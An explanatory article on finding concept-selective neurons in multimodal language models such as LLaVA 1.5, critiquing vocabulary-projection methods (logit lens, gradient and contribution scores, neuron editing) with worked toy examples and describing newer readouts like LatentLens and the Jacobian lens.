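# Finding concept-selective neurons in multimodal language models without vocabulary projections

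## What neurons are in a multimodal language model, and what it means for one to carry a concept

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, for example to caption photographs, answer questions about scenes or read documents. Its neurons are the smallest units that produce the numbers it passes from layer to layer. Some neurons respond to things a person can name. One outputs a high number when a photograph contains doughnuts, and another when it contains a lamp. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, search for such neurons to learn which parts of a model handle which concepts. Whether a neuron carries a concept depends on which of its numbers the researcher recorded and how strictly "carries" is defined.

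### From image to caption

Neuron studies often use LLaVA 1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Far stronger models now exist, but researchers still use this one because its weights are public and its design is simple. It consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

When the model receives an image of a man sitting on grass beside a red fire hydrant, its vision encoder, which works at 336 × 336 pixels, cuts the image into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. This encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that matches images with captions. For each patch it outputs a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*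 (2023), used a single matrix for this step. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the prompt's word vectors, and the same layers process both.

The language model is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers. It produces the caption one piece at a time, adding each new piece to the sequence before running again. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) describes the usual training, in which the model sees image-caption pairs and learns to give each next piece of the caption a high probability. In that paper's experiments, only the connector's weights change, whereas LLaVA's training also adjusts the language model. A LLaVA neuron may therefore fire for hydrant patches because the connector maps them near vectors the neuron already responded to, or because later training changed the language model itself.

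After all this processing, a visual token still represents its own patch to a fair degree. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA 1.5 became much worse at identifying an object when the visual tokens at its location and their neighbours, 33 tokens on average, were removed. Removing 40 random tokens did less damage. This gives some reason to treat a neuron's activity at the hydrant's patches as a response to the hydrant. However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that some visual tokens carry no useful meaning and can be removed without any loss in performance.

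A tokenizer splits the model's input text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. "Dog" is one token, but "fire hydrant" takes several, as does "doughnuts", which LLaVA 1.5 splits into "d", "ough", "n" and "uts". A concept whose name takes more than one token is called a multi-token concept.

At every position in the sequence, visual or text, the language model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector:

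$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The formulas here leave out normalisation steps. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands, and the vocabulary had three tokens. The caption so far ends in "next to a red", and the vector at that position is (0.5, 1). The unembedding matrix holds the weights (2, 0) for "fire", (1, 1) for "car" and (0, 1) for "dog". Multiplying the vector by each token's weights and summing gives scores of 1, 1.5 and 1, so "car" has the highest score. The vocabulary has no entry for "fire hydrant", so to name one, the model has to output "fire" first and the rest on later runs.

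### The neuron and its activation

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward blocks of the language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the plain form of such a block:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices, and $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $i$ owns one column of the first matrix, its input weights $w_{\text{in},i}$, and one row of the second, its output weights $w_{\text{out},i}$. Its activation is the single number

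$$a_i = f(x \cdot w_{\text{in},i})$$

and the block adds $a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$ to the residual stream, summed over all neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers a helpful picture of this: the input weights are a key that matches some pattern, the output weights are the value stored under that key, and the activation is the coefficient on the value.

Suppose one neuron in the toy model has output weights (1, 0) and an activation of 1.5. It adds (1.5, 0) to the residual stream, which becomes (2, 1). The scores are now 4 for "fire", 3 for "car" and 1 for "dog", so the next word in the caption is "fire". A vocabulary projection multiplies the neuron's output weights directly by the unembedding matrix, without showing the model any image. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to the residual stream at an intermediate layer.

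Most current open models use a gated block instead, in a form known as SwiGLU that goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among its users. Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama, has it as well. A gated neuron has a third set of weights, the gate weights, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate},i}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in},i})$$

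Swish, defined as $z/(1+e^{-z})$, behaves much like ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Below, "activation" means the whole product, since that is what multiplies the output weights.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output weights from the residual stream. For example, if the gate term is 3 and the input term is −2, Swish of 3 is about 2.86 and the activation is about −5.7. Someone who recorded only the gate would see a strong positive response and get the direction of the neuron's effect wrong. The sign is also partly arbitrary because, as Gerstner and Schütze note, flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged. A search that keeps only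 large positive activations will miss neurons that happen to have the opposite sign.

Published studies of multimodal models are often vague about which value they record as a neuron's activation. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) record "the output from the activation function" of LLaVA 1.5's feed-forward layers, which could mean the Swish term alone or the full product. They also set negative values to zero when generating explanations. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the plain, ungated formula for a LLaVA model built on Vicuna, whose blocks are gated. Anyone reproducing such work should check the code to see exactly where the value is recorded.

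LLaVA 1.5 7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so the 576 visual tokens of one image alone produce about 203 million activations. Saying that a neuron "fires for hydrants" therefore summarizes its activations across positions, and studies summarize them differently. Xu and colleagues look at the individual visual and text tokens where a neuron is most active, whereas Wang and colleagues average over the tokens of the caption the model generates.

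### The 2021 study of CLIP

The hope of finding one unit for one concept comes in large part from neuroscience. A 2005 letter in *Nature* described neurons in the human brain that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar neurons in CLIP. They looked at the dataset images that activated each neuron most, generated images to increase its activation, and showed the model pictures of English words. One neuron fired for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider".

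The best-documented case is a neuron for Donald Trump. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also fired for close associates such as Mike Pence, so how selective it appears depends on the activation threshold.

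Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer of CLIP's image side. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts, each of which made sense on its own. Zhang and colleagues summarise the usual explanation, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it must spread them over shared neurons. Conversely, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph showed San Francisco, but by OpenAI's account of the study the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron, and most people the model recognises have no neuron to themselves either.

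We can't assume these results hold for LLaVA. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. It does not generate text. Goh and colleagues studied only the image network, so when they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean letters visible in a picture. In LLaVA, the word "spider" can arrive as pixels, as a token in the prompt, or as a token the model has just produced, and a neuron may respond differently to each. The CLIP study also examined mainly a convolutional network, while LLaVA 1.5 uses a transformer version of CLIP as its image encoder. The neurons discussed here are in the language model, which comes after that encoder.

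### Four separate claims

A paper that presents a "fire hydrant neuron" may be making any of these claims:

1. Response: the neuron's activation is higher when a hydrant is present than when it is absent.
2. Selectivity: few other things raise it as much.
3. Both modalities: it responds to hydrants in images and to hydrants in text.
4. Effect: it changes what the model outputs about hydrants.

Papers often slide from one to the next, though each can hold while the one after it fails.

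A neuron that responds to one concept may also respond to others. CLIP has a neuron for the colour yellow that also fires for images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Someone who compared its responses to pictures of the words "banana" and "chair" could well find a clear difference and conclude that it was a banana neuron. They would discover the mistake only by testing it with lemons or a plain yellow square. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated concepts, are harder to identify because knowing the first concept doesn't help in choosing which others to test. Wang and colleagues expect that single neurons in multimodal language models also contribute to several concepts, to different degrees.

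A neuron can also be quite selective but respond to only one modality. For contrast, Goh and colleagues describe a unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that fires for photographs of human faces but not significantly for drawings of faces or for text. LLaVA has such neurons too. Xu and colleagues show one that is active mainly on the image patches that show a desk lamp, and they class it as a visual neuron.

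To measure how common each type is, Xu and colleagues took the 50 image-text pairs that activated each neuron most and counted how often it was strongly active on visual tokens, text tokens, or both. About 5.4% of neurons were visual with a probability above 80%, 14.2% were text neurons and 5.5% were multimodal. Another 5.7% were "unknown", with weak responses to both kinds of token. The remaining neurons, more than two thirds of the network, had no clear type. Their definition of "multimodal" is looser than the one in the third claim, because a neuron only has to be active on both kinds of token, whether or not the concept is the same. They observed that the concepts usually do match, as in a neuron that fires on patches showing doughnuts and on the pieces of the word "doughnuts" in the caption.

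But the caption came after the image, and attention lets every text position use information from the visual tokens before it. If a neuron activates strongly on "doughnuts" after a photograph of doughnuts, the cause may be the word, the photograph, or both. Showing that the neuron responds to text requires giving the model the text without the image.

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) describes such a comparison, using text alone, the image as trigger, and the standard combination of the two. In LLaVA 1.5, the neurons that contributed most when text named an entity overlapped very little with those that contributed most when an image showed it. This is evidence against the idea that the same neurons contribute most in both cases. It doesn't rule out neurons that respond more weakly to both, because the comparison covers only the top 50, 100 or 1,000. The paper places LLaVA's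 modality-specific neurons mostly in the deeper layers, while Xu and colleagues find visual and text neurons mainly in the early and middle layers and multimodal ones in higher layers. My guess is that the selection criteria explain much of this difference, since the paper ranks neurons by contribution and Xu and colleagues rank them by activation.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a strongly active component may have no influence on the output, for instance because a later layer cancels it. In the toy model, suppose the neuron that adds (1.5, 0) responds to hydrants in both pictures and text, and a neuron in a later layer adds (−1.5, 0) whenever the first one fires. The scores return to 1, 1.5 and 1, and the model writes "car" as before. Real networks also have neurons that could cancel a signal this way. In the 12 language models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, neurons in later layers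 tended to detect a direction in the residual stream and remove it.

To measure one neuron's effect on the output, a researcher has to change that neuron's activation and leave the input alone. CLIP has a neuron that fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$", and OpenAI found that adding such strings to a picture of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank. This suggests that the neuron influences the classification, but the added text also alters many other neurons, so the experiment doesn't isolate this one's effect.

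Neurons with no visible response can also affect a model's output. Xu and colleagues removed "unknown" neurons, those with the weakest responses, from LLaVA 1.5 and tested it on 1,000 visual questions. Removing 3.2% of all neurons lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 64.1%, a drop small enough to be noise in a sample of that size. Removing 14.6% lowered it to 58.9%, compared with 54.3% when they removed the same share at random. Together, the unknown neurons contributed to accuracy, but less than randomly chosen neurons did.

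## Selecting neurons by the words they promote

A neuron affects the caption through its output weights, and a vocabulary projection lists the tokens that those weights promote. If the list begins with "horses", "racing" and "ponies", the neuron gets the label "horse". In their April 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues still include vocabulary projection among six families of methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Two studies from 2023 applied it to models that take in images.

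### Reading a vector as a list of words

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream after layer $l$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if the model had stopped there:

$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = x^{(l)}\,W_U$$

The logit lens dates from 2020, and its intermediate predictions for GPT models often made intuitive sense. But in the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The method relies on middle layers representing words along the same directions as the last layer, which training doesn't guarantee.

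For a single neuron, the output weights take the place of the residual stream:

$$\text{scores}_i = w_{\text{out},i}\,W_U$$

The result depends only on the weights, so a neuron has the same word list whatever the model is looking at.

The toy model from the previous section had the token weights (2, 0) for "fire", (1, 1) for "car" and (0, 1) for "dog". Suppose its vocabulary also contains "grass", with weights (−1, 0), and that one layer has three neurons:

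| Neuron | Output weights | fire | car | dog | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | (−0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Going by the highest score in each row, A is a "fire" neuron, B a "dog" neuron and C a "grass" neuron.

When the model runs on the hydrant photograph, the residual stream at the position after "next to a red" is (0.5, 1) before this layer's neurons act, which the logit lens decodes as "car". A has an activation of 1.5, B of 0.2 and C of −2. Because C's activation is negative, the model subtracts its output weights, which raises the score of "fire" by 4, more than A does. The stream becomes (3.9, 1.2), which the logit lens decodes as "fire", with a score of 7.8. A researcher who had only the table would have classified C under "grass", although it contributes the most to "fire" here.

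### A text-only model that received images

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that combines GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without captions. A single linear layer connects the two, and it was trained on image-caption pairs while GPT-J stayed frozen. So if a GPT-J neuron responds to horses in photographs, it must have formed during training on text, which researchers can't assume for neurons in LLaVA.

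BEIT divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, and the linear layer converts each patch's vector into a visual token. GPT-J receives the 196 visual tokens followed by the words "A picture of" and completes the caption.

To test whether the linear layer alone turned a patch of a horse into something close to the word "horse" before GPT-J processed it, the researchers took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human captions and object outlines. They listed the five vocabulary tokens whose input vectors lay nearest to each visual token. For one patch in a photograph of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". They then measured how well such lists fit the images with CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP model to rate the match between a text and an image. The visual tokens scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, while nouns from the human captions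 scored 27.89.

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J. The numbers support that conclusion, but the further claim that the visual tokens "do not encode interpretable semantics" is too strong. GPT-J wrote recognisable captions from these vectors, so they must have carried information about the photographs. The test shows only that the vectors are not close to individual entries in the word list.

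To find the neurons that do the translating, the researchers scored each one at each image patch by its estimated effect on one word of the caption:

$$g_{k,c} = z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is neuron $k$'s value at that patch before the activation function, $y_c$ is the model's score for the caption word $c$, and the fraction is the slope, or how fast $y_c$ changes as $z_k$ changes. If $z_k$ is 2 and the slope is 0.3, then $g$ is 0.6, and setting $z_k$ to zero should lower the word's score by roughly 0.6. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as $z_k$ changes, and the paper calls it "a rough heuristic". It is fast to compute because one backward pass through the network yields the slopes for every neuron at every patch. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each of 28 layers, which makes about 90 million values over 196 patches.

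The word $c$ is the first noun in the caption the model generates. It comes soon after the image, so earlier caption words have had little chance to influence it. If the noun takes several tokens, $c$ is the first token.

The researchers then took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image, projected their output weights onto the vocabulary, and kept the top ten tokens as each neuron's description. For some analyses, they used only neurons they considered interpretable, meaning that at least seven of the ten tokens were English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the neurons met this criterion.

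The method therefore uses the word list both to choose neurons and to name them. The choice depends on the score of one vocabulary token, but a neuron can rank highly without promoting that token directly, because the slope also includes effects that pass through later layers. Naming depends entirely on the projection. The dictionary filter then removes any neuron whose tokens are unreadable, even if its effect is large.

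The sample results in the paper's supplement illustrate what the filter removes. Neuron 15864 in layer 9 decodes to fragments such as "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements", and it ranks among the top 20 for five of the seven sample images. It may have a general function across many images, or its score may be too high, but the projection doesn't show which. Readable descriptions can also be puzzling. For one photograph, the five highest-scoring neurons all peak at the same patch, but their word lists are about mammals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects.

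Across 1,000 COCO images, the decoded words fit the pictures better than chance. The words from the best-matching neuron for each image had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 for neurons paired with the wrong images and 23.62 for the model's own captions. Using only the best neuron for each image favors the method, since a typical neuron on the list will fit less well.

Two other tests used the neurons' activations, so they did not depend on the words. In the first, the researchers turned each neuron's activations into a map over the image, kept only the highest values, and compared the resulting region with the COCO outline of the object. They measured the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In all 12 object categories tested, the chosen neurons outlined the object better than random neurons from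 the same layers. But the match was often loose. For the eight sample images in the supplement, the average map of the top neurons had an IoU between 0.13 and 0.68.

The second test checked whether the neurons are inactive when their object is absent. For each of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers picked the 20 readable neurons that scored highly on the most images. On new photographs, each group was most active for its own class. Among individual neurons, neuron 9058 in layer 12 promotes "swimming", "fishes" and "water", and Schwettmann and colleagues found it most active on regions of water across a variety of scenes.

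Most of the high-scoring neurons lie between layers 5 and 10 of 28. This makes their word lists less certain, because many later layers process the neurons' output before it reaches the unembedding matrix. The paper acknowledges that using the output vocabulary at every layer is a simplifying assumption.

Finally, the researchers tested the neurons' effect on the caption by ablation, which means switching neurons off and comparing the output. They ablated neurons in order of score. Ablating 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged.

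The captions often shifted to something related before losing all connection to the subject. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a lioness" after 400 removals and "a tiger" after 3,200. "A man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake" after only 50. When the researchers removed only readable neurons, the second caption still described surfing after 1,600 removals, which suggests that neurons rejected by the dictionary filter contributed to the surfing description. A caption about a cake, however, changed sooner when only readable neurons were removed.

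The ablation supports the score as a way of ranking neurons, at least in large groups. It provides little evidence for the neurons' labels, because removing thousands of neurons at once can't show that the one labelled "horses" contributes that concept.

### A score without gradients

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, objected to the cost of computing gradients and derived a score that needs only a forward pass. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final stream is a sum, and so is the score of any token $t$. With $u_t$ for that token's column in the unembedding matrix, $x^{0}$ for the stream before the first layer and $L$ for the number of layers,

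$$\text{score}(t) = x^{0}\cdot u_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{Attention}^{l}\cdot u_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{FFN}^{l}\cdot u_t$$

Each feed-forward output is itself a sum over neurons, of activation times output weights. The last term therefore splits into one number per neuron:

$$s^{l}_{i,t} = a^{l}_i\,(w^{l}_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t)$$

This is the contribution score. Its derivation drops the starting vector $x^0$ and everything the attention blocks add, and its formulas omit normalisation. In the toy model, the 7.8 for "fire" consists of 1 from the earlier stream, 3 from A, −0.2 from B and 4 from C. Pan and colleagues would leave out the 1 and rank the neurons C, A, B. Their score includes the activation with its sign, so it does not wrongly assign C to "grass".

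The sum is exact apart from the normalisation, but it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the word. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 detects the hydrant and switches on a neuron in layer 30, which then promotes "fire". The contribution score attributes the whole effect to the layer 30 neuron, whereas the gradient score can attribute part of it to the layer 5 neuron. One of the paper's examples fits this account. For the word "church" in a LLaVA caption, the top three neurons by contribution score were in layers 31, 34 and 39, while the top three by gradient score were in layers 9, 20 and 24.

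The two scores also use activations from different positions. Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons at the image patches. The contribution score uses the neuron's activation at the last position in the sequence, where the model is about to output the noun, and ignores its activations on the visual tokens. A neuron that responds only to the preceding text could therefore rank highly.

With this method, the word list determines both the choice of neurons and their names. The factor $w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t$ is a vocabulary projection, so a neuron needs a sizeable entry for the token to score at all. The researchers describe each chosen neuron by its top ten tokens from the same projection. The score covers only one token at a time. For a noun that takes several tokens, such as "doughnuts", it can rank neurons by how strongly they promote a piece such as "d" or "ough", but not by how strongly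 they promote the full word. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed another attribution method for multimodal models.

### How Pan and colleagues tested the chosen neurons

The experiments used a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 256 visual tokens per image, and InstructBLIP, built on Vicuna-7B, which compresses each image into 32. The researchers drew 1,000 random images from SBU Captions, a collection of a million captioned photographs, and had each model describe them in a few words. They then used a language-processing tool to extract the nouns from these descriptions and ranked all neurons for each noun.

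They compared their choices with those of the gradient score, for which they took each neuron's highest value over the patches, and with a simple baseline that picks the neurons with the highest activations at the last position. For "church", their own top neuron in LLaVA decodes to "church", "Church", "churches", "Kirche" and "Kirchen", the last two being German. The gradient score's top neuron decodes to "dex", "igung", "nomin" and "pill". Over the whole sample, they measured how closely the tokens of the top ten neurons matched the noun, using BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's vectors:

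| Model | Highest activation | Gradient score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |

The contribution score also ranks first on two other text-similarity measures. But the comparison is circular, because the contribution score selects neurons whose output weights project strongly onto "church", and the test then checks whether those weights project onto words like "church". A neuron could pass without responding to churches in images. The gradient score may rank low only because the neurons it finds affect the output through later layers.

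The projection factor also affects the paper's stability tests. In one, the researchers shuffled the image patches before the language model received them and checked how many of the top 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons stayed the same. More neurons stayed the same with their score than with the gradient score. In another, they took five images that shared a noun and counted the neurons that made the top 100 for all five. The overlap was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP, compared with mostly under 10% and 30% for the gradient score. This is some evidence that the models reuse neurons across images. But both tests compare cases where the model is about to output the same noun, and the projection factor is fixed for a given noun, so some overlap is built into the score. The shuffling test also leaves out nouns that disappear from the caption after shuffling.

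A more serious problem is that a neuron can pass the specificity test without being selective. The test compared the chosen neurons' scores for related concepts with their scores for random ones. For the top ten neurons, the averages were 2.333 against 0.014 in LLaVA and 1.774 against 0.008 in InstructBLIP. Neuron A in the toy model shows how such gaps can arise without selectivity. If A had an activation of 1.5 on every image, its score would still be 3 for "fire" and 0 for "dog". To show that a neuron is selective, a study has to compare its activations on different inputs, without the projection.

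One test does use activations on the image. For LLaVA, the researchers mapped the chosen neurons' activity over the image patches, and in the examples they show, the active regions mostly cover the named object. They couldn't do this for InstructBLIP because its 32 visual tokens don't correspond to patches.

### Perturbing and editing the neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the output, Pan and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. In their main example, LLaVA had written "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". With noise in the "sky" neurons, it wrote a fluent description of a tree that no longer mentioned the sky. It produced gibberish when the noise was in the "tree" or "branches" neurons, and its output did not change when the noise was in five random neurons.

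Random neurons are a weak control here. The model multiplies a neuron's output weights by its activation, so noise in the weights has an effect proportional to that activation. The contribution score favours neurons with large activations, while a random neuron may be almost inactive at that moment. A fairer control would use neurons that are equally active but promote other words.

The editing experiment is more informative. Here the researchers changed the output weights of about five neurons so that they would promote a new word instead of the old one. For each neuron, an optimiser ran for 1,000 steps to find a change $\Delta w$ that makes this quantity small:

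$$a_i\,\big(w'\cdot u_{\text{old}} - w'\cdot u_{\text{new}}\big) + \beta\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert, \qquad w' = w_{\text{out},i} + \Delta w$$

The first part falls as the neuron promotes the new word more and the old word less. The second part, with $\beta$ set to 4, keeps the change small. After such an edit, "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree" in both models. Other edits worked less well. For example, when the target was "clock", LLaVA wrote "a clock clockwise, a clock on a tree, and a clock in a tree".

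The new word by itself proves little, because pushing any active neuron hard enough towards "monkey" could make a model write "monkey". Testing the edited model on other pictures gives better evidence. The researchers changed "bird" to "cat" in LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach. For another photograph, of a bird in a puddle, the edited model wrote "a cat sitting in a puddle of water", so the edited neurons must have been active for that bird too. Its caption for a river without birds did not change. However, with one photograph of each kind, the test can't show whether the neurons respond to birds, to animals in general, or to a sentence that is about to name an animal.

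The edit replaces a single token with another, which the paper lists as a limitation because many words consist of several tokens. To turn the cat into a fire hydrant, the researchers could make the neurons promote "fire", but they would depend on the model to add "hydrant".

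## What vocabulary projections miss, and what newer readouts repair

A vocabulary projection treats a vector from any layer as if it came from the last layer, and it can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. Both cause errors, and in 2026 researchers published several readouts meant to correct them. Most of these read the residual stream rather than single neurons, so only part of the improvement helps with finding a neuron selective for a concept such as hydrants.

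### How a word list can mislead

A projection can return the piece "fire" for a fire hydrant, but also for a campfire or a fire engine. Adding up the scores of the pieces doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then get the same vector (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) scores "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately for the phrase "a woman in a blue shirt", but a woman in a white shirt under a blue sky would match all three. Whether a word splits can even depend on the space before it. In the Qwen3-VL tokenizer, "bicycle" is one token after a space but otherwise becomes "b" and "icycle" (Huang and Wang, 2026, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*).

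Early layers also may not use the same directions as the last layer, and this mismatch can produce a wrong word as well as an unreadable one. In the toy model, "fire" has the weights (2, 0), "car" (1, 1) and "dog" (0, 1). Suppose a later layer swaps the two numbers in the residual stream, and the vector for a hydrant patch is (−0.5, 3) before the swap. The scores at that point are −1 for "fire", 2.5 for "car" and 3 for "dog", so the logit lens returns "dog". In nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens gave sensible words for fewer than 25% of visual tokens in the lower layers. In the three that used the language model OLMo-7B, the share rose to 60–80% at layers 24 and 30.

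Late layers have a different problem because a language model learns to turn the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token. A late readout may therefore show what would come next instead of what is there. In an image containing printed words, Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens returned "es" or "potato" at a patch showing "couch", which would complete "couches" or "couch potato". A neuron whose word list begins with "hydrant" may likewise respond to hydrants, or it may respond to the word "fire" and promote "hydrant" as a likely next word.

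Some things have no common name, such as the texture of wet tarmac. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suspect that some abstract concepts correspond only loosely to many different tokens, which makes them hard to read even if the model has a single direction for them. A readout can also miss information that visual tokens contain. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed from visual tokens a few directions that all kinds of text share, and found that a simple classifier then recognised objects better. This suggests that those directions had been masking part of what the image patches showed.

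Finally, a neuron that affects the output through later neurons may have no readable word list. For example, the toy model's residual stream could have a third number, with a weight of zero for every token. An early neuron, D, detects hydrants and adds 1 to that number, so its projection is zero for every token. But if a later neuron reads the third number and adds the same amount to the first, D raises the score of "fire" by 2.

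### Comparing patches with words in context

Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, replaces the word list with a large collection of words in context. The researchers ran about three million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, through each language model and saved the residual stream at individual words in eight layers. To describe a visual token, they find the five saved vectors closest in direction to its own, from any of those layers, and return the words with their phrases. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The phrases also let them rejoin split words, such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry".

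The LatentLens paper compares its method with the logit lens and with a search for the nearest input word vectors, using 15 models. Nine are pairings of three language models with three vision encoders, and the other six are existing models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of a method's top five words for a visual token fit the image, which had the token's patch marked. Averaged over all models and layers, it judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest input words and 24% with the logit lens.

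To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 84.4% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 used a generous standard that counted a word if it described something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture, so the 68% is not the share of patches that LatentLens names correctly. The same standard applied to all three methods, so the gap between them is still informative.

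The experiments also suggest why word lists work so badly on images. Visual tokens just entering the language model most resembled text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the input words. This fits the earlier GPT-J result, in which visual tokens had no relevant words nearby but still led to recognisable captions. The resemblance seems to depend on training with captions. When the researchers trained a connector only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of interpretable visual tokens fell by 34 percentage points.

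LatentLens has its own weaknesses. In some models, a few saved vectors were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. This kept the average for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 33–35%. In November 2026, the researchers reported that rescaling each dimension of the vectors fixed the problem and gave roughly 50–80% across all layers. The matches also depend on Visual Genome, which leaves out most scientific images. Retraining one connector from a different random start changed about half of the top five words, although the new words had similar meanings. The researchers did not test whether a model uses what LatentLens finds when answering.

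The preparation takes only about 13 hours and 26 GB of storage per language model. A random 1% of the collection worked almost as well, with 67% of visual tokens interpretable compared with 72% for the full collection in the three models tested.

### Following a vector through the later layers

The Jacobian lens keeps the word list but estimates what the later layers will do to a vector before it reaches the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ changes the final residual stream, both at the same position and at later ones. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 text prompts and insert the result into the logit lens. Leaving out normalisation, this gives

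$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = x^{(l)}\,J_l\,W_U$$

Row $i$ of $J_l$ holds the average change in the final vector for each unit of change in the $i$-th number at layer $l$. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the formula becomes the ordinary logit lens. In the toy example with the swap, $J_l$ also swaps the numbers, turning (−0.5, 3) into (3, −0.5), and "fire" gets the highest score, 6. The Jacobian also includes the path from neuron D through the later neuron, so D's word list now begins with "fire".

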